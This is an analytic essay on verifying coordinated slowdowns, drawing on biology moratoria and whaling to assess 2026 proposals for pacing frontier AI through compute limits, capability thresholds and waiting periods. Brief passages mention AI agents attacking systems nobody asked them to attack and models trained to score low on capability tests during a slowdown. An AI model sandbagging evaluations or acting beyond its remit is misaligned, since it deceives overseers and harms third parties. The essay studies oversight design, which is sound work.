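# Verifying coordinated slowdowns: what past technology pauses show about pacing frontier AI

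## The pauses, and what it means to verify one

Several times since the 1970s, scientists and governments have agreed to hold back a technology because they did not yet understand its dangers. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 2012 virologists stopped work on strains of bird flu that could spread between mammals. Since 2015 scientific bodies have asked researchers and doctors not to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for the means to do something similar with AI, which they call pacing.

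A slowdown is any agreed reduction in the pace of developing a technology, and a pause is a slowdown in which the activity stops for a time. A party that keeps either kind of agreement gives something up, perhaps a discovery or a product, and wants to know whether the others are doing the same. Monitoring means gathering information about what the parties do, and verification means judging from that information whether a party is keeping its commitment. The biologists relied mostly on informal means: funding rules, committees inside universities, and the fact that people in a small field tend to know what their rivals are working on. It is much less clear whether an AI slowdown could rely on the same means.

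### Three pauses in biology

Researchers published the first successful recombinant DNA work in 1972, and some scientists worried that altered organisms might escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) reports that researchers universally observed the request, although some disputed that the hazards were severe enough to justify it. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, California, replaced most of the pause with graded safety measures. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began revising them within months, as evidence grew that scientists had overestimated the risks.

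Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments are those that could make a virus more dangerous to people. In 2011, groups in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had made the bird flu virus H5N1 transmissible between mammals. Thirty-nine leading influenza researchers declared a sixty-day pause on such work in January 2012, extended it indefinitely, and ended it in early 2013, before the United States had adopted specific rules for the work. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted that pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new procedure for reviewing such proposals.

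Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that children inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. They left laboratory research open and set no end date. The statement was not binding, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. The organisers of a third summit, in 2023, still called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being, so the pause has never been formally lifted. It is debatable whether it was ever enacted. Herzog and Parson, writing four months after the first summit, left germline editing out of their comparison because they counted it as a pause that had only been proposed.

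### From definition to response

An agreement to hold back a technology depends on four steps. The parties define the activity they are giving up, and someone monitors what they do. Someone then judges whether the findings amount to a breach, which is any act the agreement forbids, deliberate or not. If there is a breach, a response has to follow, which may be a correction, a penalty, or the other parties' decision to drop their own restraint.

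According to Herzog and Parson, anyone who designs a pause has to decide its scope, who adopts it, who is bound by it, and the conditions for ending it. The scope and ending conditions define the pause, while the choice of actors also determines the possible responses to a violation. A group that binds itself will often have nothing stronger than persuasion to use against a member who breaks the pause, whereas an outside authority may be able to withdraw funding or apply the law.

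In its 2014 funding pause, the US government had the means to verify and enforce compliance at laboratories it funded, but not at privately funded ones. It named the viruses and the kind of experiment covered. Its agencies already received proposals and reports from the scientists they funded, and officials could decide whether a project fell under the rule and withhold the grant if it did. The government only asked privately funded laboratories to stop voluntarily. The same definition applied to them, but the government had no grant reports from them and no grant to withhold.

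The speed of verification also matters. A breakout is a secret or sudden return to the forbidden activity to gain a decisive lead, and the response window is the time between detecting a breakout and when a response would be too late. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause might have published before a colleague, but this would have done little harm to anyone else unless the organism escaped. If a breakout could give one company or country a lead that nobody else could close, a correct judgement that took six months would be nearly useless.

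### Missed breaches and false alarms

Monitors can miss a breach or accuse a party that has kept its word. When breaches are rare, even a reasonably accurate method can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose monitors check 1,000 laboratories, 10 of which are breaking the rules. Their method flags 90 percent of the laboratories that break the rules, but it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 990 that comply. The monitors will catch 9 of the 10 violators and raise 99 false alarms, so 9 of their 108 alarms, or one in twelve, will be correct.

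In general, if p is the share of parties in breach, s the chance that the method flags a breach, and f the chance that it flags a party that complies, then the chance that an alarm is correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If 1 percent of laboratories are cheating (p = 0.01), about 8 percent of alarms are correct. If half were cheating, the same method would give 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 90 percent of alarms would be correct. A single alarm is therefore weaker evidence of cheating when fewer laboratories cheat.

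The usual remedy is to check the 108 flagged laboratories again. If the second check is equally accurate and independent of the first, it should leave about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones, so a laboratory flagged twice has close to even odds of being in breach. The second check also misses roughly one more breach, so about two of the original ten now go undetected. These figures depend heavily on the checks being independent. A laboratory that does unusual but innocent work may well look odd to both inspectors for the same reason.

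The right balance between missed breaches and false alarms depends on the harm each would do. A missed breach may matter little if the offender ran one careless experiment, but a great deal if it was attempting a breakout. A false alarm can force an innocent party to reveal its secrets to inspectors, and it can give a reluctant party an excuse to leave the agreement. After enough false alarms, people stop acting on the true ones. Checking an alarm again takes time, which a short response window may not allow.

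### A true pause, or a ban under another name

In 1997, the physician Cook-Deegan wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which President Clinton had asked for advice on human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. The paper distinguishes a true moratorium, which suspends an activity pending further analysis, from what Cook-Deegan calls "a ban I don't want to call a ban". This distinction affects what there is to verify. His classic example of a true moratorium is the recombinant DNA pause, during which scientists refrained from experiments while they worked out safe practices.

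Cook-Deegan's example of the other kind is research on human fetuses and embryos. Congress wrote its restrictions in temporary language because it authorises and funds the NIH for limited terms, but in his reading it intended a permanent ban on federal money for controversial experiments. Later history supports that reading. Herzog and Parson, writing in 2016, found that Congress had attached a version of the same funding ban to every health appropriation since the mid-1990s.

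Verifying a true pause means checking whether the parties have stopped and whether the work that should end the pause is making progress. In a disguised ban, the second check is a formality, and the people under restraint know it, so they have less reason to cooperate and more reason to look for a way around the ban. Fetal and embryo research continued at private centres, and Cook-Deegan concluded that by declining to fund the work, the government had lost the ability to control or even monitor it.

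Some cases fall between the two. In the 1980s and 1990s the NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA said it would not "at present" consider proposals for inherited genetic changes. Cook-Deegan took this to mean that the committee might reconsider if approached in the right way, whereas German law made the same intervention a crime. The 2015 summit statement on germline editing is closer to the American wording, but one of its two conditions for proceeding is a broad societal consensus, which nobody has a test for. If nobody can tell when a pause should end, it may become a ban without anyone having decided to impose one.

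### Three purposes and their demands on a checker

Herzog and Parson sorted twelve pauses, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, by purpose into risk-management, principled-conflict and bargaining types. A little over half fit one type cleanly, and the rest are mixtures.

A risk-management pause gives people time to study a danger and build controls. The recombinant DNA and virus pauses are the clearest examples. The people who do the work often support such a pause, because they share the worry or would rather write the rules themselves than leave it to legislators. Their support makes monitoring easier, since colleagues have some reason to watch one another, but it also makes the decision to resume more suspect. The influenza researchers declared both the start and the end of their own pause, and many outsiders thought a small group of insiders had dominated the debate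 during it.

A risk-management pause can also be hard to verify because it has to stop the dangerous work while allowing research that measures the danger, and a checker has to tell the two apart. Herzog and Parson consider this straightforward in the recombinant DNA and virus cases, where the main risk was escape from the laboratory and people could study containment without doing the risky experiments. They find it much harder for climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, which was the main subject of their paper. Research that would reveal its risks includes field experiments that differ from full deployment only in degree.

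Principled-conflict pauses arise when opponents consider an activity wrong in itself, whatever its risks. Fetal research is the only pure case among the twelve. Herzog and Parson conjecture that insiders will never support a pause of this type, so an outside authority has to impose it. If so, a checker should expect little voluntary disclosure and many narrow readings of the rules. Better measurements may not help. Under the whaling moratorium, a mixed case, a scientific committee repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risk of extinction. Opponents of whaling carried on their moral argument by raising doubts about verification, criticising the committee's methods or questioning whether anyone could enforce catch limits.

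In a bargaining pause, parties with well-understood interests suspend some tempting act that would wreck a negotiation or escalate a conflict. Nuclear testing and claims to Antarctic territory are clear examples. Where each side fears that the other will exploit its restraint, the evidence has to convince a rival who will discount the restrained party's own reports. There is usually no higher authority to impose a penalty, so the others' main response is to resume as well. Such pauses can still last. Herzog and Parson noted in 2016 that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a halt to testing, with no treaty in force.

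### What people propose for AI

Compute means the chips and computing operations that developers use to train or run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model or a new version of it. Pretraining is the first large stage of that run, in which a language model learns to predict text. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Nearly every proposal mentions compute because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that more than a decade of evidence supports this pattern.

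A slowdown could restrict a model's training, its use inside the company, or its public release. Outsiders can see a release but mostly cannot see training or internal use. Internal use worries advocates of pacing most, because companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If that process ran without human guidance, it would be full recursive self-improvement.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They reasoned that capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, that society might need the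 option to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

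1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Pacing, in Amodei's sense, means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that third parties confirm it. It does not mean halting training. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Checking Amodei's version requires judging whether safeguards are adequate, while checking the other requires measuring a model's capability and establishing when it was built.

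On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, gives their content roughly as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties test the models and can block both releases and internal training.
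3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A waiting period applies before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not improved to match.

An alternative to such thresholds is to slow development by limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers thresholds, because they reward companies for building safer technology. That is a sensible point about incentives, but thresholds are somewhat harder to verify, because inspectors can at least try to count chips, whereas whether safeguards are "matching" is a matter of expert opinion.

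Anthropic also put off pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on more capable successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh, Anthropic's staff may still use the model for safety and security work during the 14 days. Whether they had breached the commitment would therefore depend on what they used the model for.

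Pacing looks like a mixture of risk management and bargaining, because its advocates want time to study a danger but are also competitors who fear losing ground to one another. (The parties in Herzog and Parson's bargaining cases were all states, but Herzog and Parson could readily imagine businesses doing the same.) The boundary problem resembles that of climate engineering, because much of the research on making frontier models safe needs frontier models. The response window may also be short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and Lotz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* as saying that US companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart. On those figures, another company could take the lead while monitors spent two months on a second look.

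### The case against slowing

Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, whose only safe course is to stop, not just slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. His objection concerns the third link in the chain, the judgement, so it would apply even if every company reported honestly.

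The more common objection is that slowing down is infeasible, or that it gives the lead to whoever does not slow down. Amodei accepts this objection to a full stop, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. But the objection also has some force against his own milder plan. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of that lead. The real loss would presumably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, but the wait would recur with every new frontier model.

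According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. Whether the advantage is large enough is an empirical question that the two estimates above leave largely open. The objection would be much weaker if China slowed too and the United States could confirm it. Amodei promised only to attempt this coordination, "to the extent this is possible", and he named the difficulty of verifying compliance as a challenge to take seriously.

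## Defining the activity that is paused

Verification needs rules that separate banned work from permitted work clearly enough that two honest observers would classify the same project the same way. Otherwise even perfect inspection cannot settle whether a party has broken the agreement. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 laboratories are breaking the rules. Suppose competent experts would also disagree about whether the rules cover the work of one laboratory in twenty. Inspectors who could see everything would then face about 50 disputes over wording alongside the 10 real breaches, and any of the 10 violators could claim that its case was also a dispute over wording.

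Proposals to pause climate engineering show how easily people skip defining the activity. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium, and describe their details as variable, ambiguous or incomplete. Meanwhile, a few small experiments had gone ahead, helped by private money, unclear rules and organisers who concealed their intentions. The usual definition of climate engineering depends partly on intention, which an inspector cannot observe.

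### The funding pause of 2014

The United States has defined risky pathogen research four times since 2014. Before 2014, the debate was about publication. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how government advisers first recommended removing some details from the bird flu papers, then had to choose between publishing them in full and not at all. The 2014 pause applied at an earlier stage of research, when experiments are funded.

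On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated to confer attributes" on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses that would make them more pathogenic, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. Anyone could apply much of this rule by reading a proposal. It covered every strain of influenza but excluded computer modelling and work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

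"Reasonably anticipated" was the hard part, because applying it meant predicting an experiment's result. CRS, the research service of the US Congress, described the same pause as covering projects *intended* to enhance the virus, which is a different test. A virologist who adapts the MERS virus to mice to test a vaccine does not intend to make a more dangerous virus, but can reasonably anticipate one that does more harm to a mammal. The official wording therefore stops a project that the intent test would allow.

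By that November, the NIH had identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and had written to their lead scientists asking them to assess whether it applied (U.S. Government, 2014). Funding agencies decided unclear cases one by one. So the scientists who stood to lose their experiments were the first to interpret the rule, though they also knew the experiments best. Two laboratories doing the same work could have different obligations, because the government stopped work under existing contracts but only asked holders of existing grants to pause.

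An agency head could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Since nearly half of the projects were exempted, either officials interpreted "urgently" loosely or the definition covered a good deal of useful work. The MERS exemptions suggest that the definition was too wide, because the virus had been killing people since 2012 and researchers needed an animal to test treatments in.

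### Three reviews in five years

The Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), agencies were supposed to flag grant applications for experiments that could produce a new pandemic, and the government could then refuse funding or require extra safety measures.

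P3CO replaced the list of three viruses with a rule covering the enhancement of any pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It excluded surveillance and vaccine development. The rule therefore covered more pathogens but set a higher threshold for potential harm. By early 2023, the department's review group had examined only three projects.

A low count is not proof of a bad definition, since scientists may have stopped proposing such work. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in January 2023 that the framework had no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Without one, the department could not be confident that agencies were referring everything they should. (The NIH's decision that the 2014 pause did not cover EcoHealth Alliance's grant for bat coronavirus research turned on the same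 phrase.)

Two months later the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, called the definition too narrow because it emphasized pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. That objection seems right, since a virus that spread as easily as a cold and killed one patient in 200 might not count as highly virulent but could kill millions of people. The board also wanted to remove the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

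Critics quoted by Zimmer and Mueller complained that the reviews were largely secret and did not cover research without government funding. The secrecy also made the definition harder to improve. Vague legal terms usually become clearer through published decisions, but the three reviews were confidential, so other scientists could not learn from them how the definition was applied.

### From a list of viruses to any organism

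The next attempt came in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new policy would put more studies through special review, though fewer than a proposal from the previous year would have. The policy replaced the term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explained, the older term was somewhat vague. It also finally defined "reasonably anticipated" outcomes as those that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded outcomes they thought technically possible but highly unlikely.

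Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance", although he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work. Scientists still made the initial decision about whether the rules covered their project, and those who decided that they did had to notify the agency that funded it, according to The Dispatch. "Non-trivial" also has no fixed numerical meaning, so a reviewer who puts the bar at 1 percent and another who puts it at 10 percent will disagree about an experiment with a 5 percent chance of producing a more dangerous virus.

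Nobody found out how well this would have worked. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House 120 days to replace the policy. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

In the meantime, agencies had to use the order's definition to decide which grants to suspend. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts had called its wording vague and overly broad and feared that it would curtail studies with little risk and high potential benefit. The suspensions partly supported these concerns. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, reports that the NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half were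 on tuberculosis. Scientists do not usually consider tuberculosis a likely source of a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without directly using a pathogen.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the broad approach, and describes the change as a shift from lists to risk. It prohibits federal funding for research with any biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes:

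1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Read literally, these cover a lot of ordinary microbiology, since adapting a human virus to mice changes its host range. Narrowing them depends mostly on a further condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Examples include a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system, losses of trade, and knowledge that is itself hazardous. A footnote adds that a possible contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against these harms. An observer therefore has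 to forecast the experiment's result, its effect on society and its benefits. If two observers agreed on each forecast 90 percent of the time, independently of the other forecasts, they would agree on all three only 73 percent of the time.

The policy also has a lower tier for research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes. Such research is eligible for funding after an independent body reviews it and confirms that it falls outside the prohibited class. The policy reuses the "non-trivial likelihood" formula of 2024 to define "has the potential". It does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase separates projects the government may fund from those it may not.

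| Rule | Organisms | Change that triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Greater harm, or greater spread by the respiratory route, in mammals | No new federal funding |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Enhancement of either property | Review before funding |
| 2024 policy | Listed agents, and any pathogen with pandemic potential | Listed experimental outcomes, or enhanced pandemic potential | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
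| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Any of seven outcomes, if the social consequences could be serious | No federal funding |

Lipsitch, who wanted tighter rules, said that the ways of implementing the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall made the more basic objection that researchers run experiments because they cannot always predict what will happen (虎嗅网). The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would impede the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

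There is an argument for a broad definition, though. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of research that could significantly endanger American lives. The policy covers mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might in theory threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one, so a list of known pathogens would not include it. A short list would be much easier to verify, but it would protect only against dangers that somebody has already thought of. On this record, critics were largely correct that the 2017 definition was too narrow and that the recent one covers safe work.

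The 2025 suspensions continue until the review body exists and the agencies have issued guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) allows 90 days to set up the body and 120 days to issue the guidance, so the deadlines fall in October and November 2026. Another passage gives agencies 180 days to issue their guidance, which would move that deadline to mid-January 2027.

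### Research whaling

Exceptions are part of the definition, and a party under pressure will look to them first. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1985/86 season. But under Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, a government could still permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and could set the number itself. The same article required permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so the meat could legally be sold.

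In the 31 years before the moratorium, Japan killed about 840 whales for research worldwide. It began an Antarctic research programme in 1987 and killed more than 6,700 minke whales under it over 18 years. It killed about 3,600 more minke whales under a second programme between 2005 and 2014. The whaling that the moratorium allowed looked the same at sea as the whaling it was meant to stop. Japan did not hide its catch, so counting whales could not settle whether they were killed for research.

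Australia took the matter to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014, by twelve votes to four, that the permits for the second programme were not for purposes of scientific research. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, not what Japanese officials privately intended. They noted that it had produced two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine whales. This was a much better test than the government's own description of its purpose, but the ruling came 27 years after the first Antarctic permits. Japan then designed a new programme with a quota of 333 minke whales a year and ran it until leaving the commission in 2019.

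A scientist who wanted an exemption from the 2014 virus pause had to persuade the head of a funding agency. The whaling pause lacked this safeguard, because governments that wanted to continue whaling issued their own permits.

### When technique overtakes the wording

Rules on germline editing do not clearly cover mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have 37 genes of their own, which pass from mother to child, and faults in them can cause fatal diseases. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the intended mother's egg, before or after fertilisation, into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. They do not edit any genes, but the child has DNA from three people, and a daughter will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

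In 2014 the British health department accepted that mitochondrial replacement changed the germline. But its working definition of "genetic modification" covered only changes to the DNA in the nucleus, which excluded the procedure. Parliament approved mitochondrial replacement in 2015, and ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

The United States took the opposite approach. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications that involve embryos with a "heritable genetic modification". In 2016, a committee of the National Academies suggested that any trials should begin with male embryos only. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so in the committee's view the change would not be heritable. On that reading, the ban would cover the procedure in female embryos but not the same procedure in male ones. The disagreement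 in both countries was about words that lawmakers had mostly chosen with other techniques in mind, not about the biology.

The recombinant DNA rules have a similar problem. The NIH's guidelines still define the research they cover by its method, the use of recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. Natural viruses can be dangerous without being modified, and an August 2026 draft (NIH, 2026) proposes to cover research with biohazards generally, including toxins and unmodified microbes that cause human disease. It took half a century to propose this change. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Wolinetz (2024) recommends "flexible, responsive oversight instruments" because policy moves more slowly than science. But every update also gives the parties another chance to argue about which research is covered.

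### A fixed limit on training compute

The most popular way to define a pause on AI development is to limit training compute, because the limit can be stated as a number. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The developer knows this figure best, but cloud companies could estimate it for their customers, and inspectors could try to infer it from chips.

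The number drifts because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months. If C is the compute needed today and h the halving time in months, then the compute needed after t months is

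C × 2^(−t/h).

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations because a run of that size produces a model with some worrying ability. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a company could build an equally capable model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, one eighth of the limit, without breaking the agreement. A run at the limit could produce a model that would take 8 × 10²⁶ operations today.

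The parties could lower the limit on a schedule, but they would have to choose the schedule in advance. With a halving time of 14 months, the compute needed after two years is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations; with 5 months it is about 3.6 × 10²⁴, less than an eighth as much. The halving-time estimate is also based on data that end in 2023 and on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. Progress may well be faster now. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That finding is about capability, not compute, but if the halving time also fell to four months, the compute needed would fall 64-fold over two years.

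Lowering the limit brings in smaller developers, most of them harmless, so a larger share of alarms is false. It is also debatable which operations count. For example, a company might use one model to generate training data for another, or improve a finished model's results without further training by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

### Capability scores and release dates

Amodei's aim, stated in September, is to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A pace is a change per unit of time, so measuring it requires a scale that shows how far one model is above another. A capability score would be a more direct measure than compute of what people care about, and government testers or licensed third parties could do the measuring.

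A model's score depends on how it is tested. In December 2024 the organisation ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of visual reasoning puzzles. It scored 75.7 percent within a set cost limit, and 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much computing. With a threshold of 80 percent, honest testers could have disagreed about whether to stop the model, depending on how much computing they allowed. Scores also rise when test questions leak into training data, and tests lose their value once most models pass. Under a slowdown, a developer would also want its model to score low, and could test carelessly or train the model to do badly on the questions that matter.

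Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. This gives a smoother scale than an exam with a maximum mark. However, two companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and count its units the same way, and perplexity may miss abilities that a model gains after pretraining.

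Release dates are public, but they are an unreliable measure of AI development because release is a commercial decision. A company can offer a model to a few chosen customers or use it only for internal research. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse, according to Parekh. Under a rule based on release dates, this would count as a slowdown even if the company's researchers were using the unreleased models heavily.

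### The share of research done by AI, and a speed limit

A slowdown could also limit how much of the research AI does. In the passage Häggström quotes from the November essay, Amodei calls recursive self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities". It ranges from using AI to write code that filters data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient, as companies have done for years, to full recursive self-improvement. Parekh divides the spectrum into three stages, according to whether AI helps with the research, does most of it under human supervision, or does all of it, and places the industry in the second.

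A company could report the share of its research that AI performs, and embedded evaluators could check the figure against its internal records, but it is hard to choose what to count. If a team completes 100 tasks a month, half done by people and half by AI, and then has its AI run 900 small extra experiments, AI's share rises from 50 to 95 percent (950 of 1,000 tasks), although the people do exactly what they did before. This rise would reflect a large change in the company's research if the extra experiments produce the next model, but a small one if they are trivial. A better measure might be how much AI speeds up research, but that requires an estimate of how fast the company would move without AI, which is harder to make as fewer of its researchers work that way.

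Amodei's speed limit avoids measuring the share because it only requires companies to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day version is an experiment, not a permanent commitment. A waiting period is easier to check than a percentage, but three other terms still need definitions.

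The proposed law has to specify which models must wait. It would cover those with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant a gain of ten points on some index over the previous model, a company could build three models, each four points better than the last, and gain twelve points without waiting. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

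Another issue is when the period starts. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but developers often keep training a model after it has become useful, and they save working copies along the way. A company could use an early copy to help develop the model's successor before the official version was finished.

The third is the forbidden purpose. Anthropic's promise covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but not safety work. A model that finds errors in training code may make its successor both safer and more capable. The company would in effect decide for itself whether such work was allowed, as the whaling governments did when they issued their own research permits. An evaluator could borrow the court's approach and ask whether a project's design and scale fit its stated safety aim, rather than guess at the researchers' intentions, but would have to answer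 within days, unlike the court.

Even the time gained depends on the definitions. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point of no return, which makes the total delay 6 × 14 = 84 days, provided that no progress happens during the waits. If each wait lasted 60 to 90 days, the total would be 360 to 540 days. But a company that made the same progress in three larger steps would wait half as long, so the rule would give companies an incentive to make bigger jumps between models. A wait that grew with the size of the jump would remove that incentive, though it would again require a scale of capability that rival companies accept.

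## Funding conditions and local review committees

Once an agreement defines the work it forbids, someone has to decide which projects fit the definition. For recombinant DNA, the NIH left most of these decisions to the universities it funded. Each university formed a committee to review its own scientists' work, and the NIH could withhold grants if they broke the rules. In September 2026 six American technology companies promised to review their AI work in a broadly similar way, but they do not depend on public grants.

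### How the 1976 guidelines worked

Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, issued the guidelines in June 1976. According to the biochemist Maxine Singer, an NIH committee took a year and a half to write them. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) recalls that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes. In the field's early decades, they worked with viruses on open tables and sucked cultures up through a glass tube, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

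A scientist who wanted to do an experiment with NIH money went through roughly these steps:

1. Look up the type of experiment in the guidelines, which banned a few types and assigned the others a level of physical and biological containment.
2. Choose bacteria and a carrier for the foreign DNA that the NIH had certified for that level.
3. Submit the plan to the university's institutional biosafety committee, which reviewed the laboratory, its procedures and the training of its staff.
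4. Have the university send the NIH a memorandum of agreement covering the work.
5. Report any safety problems in writing, to both the committee and the NIH.

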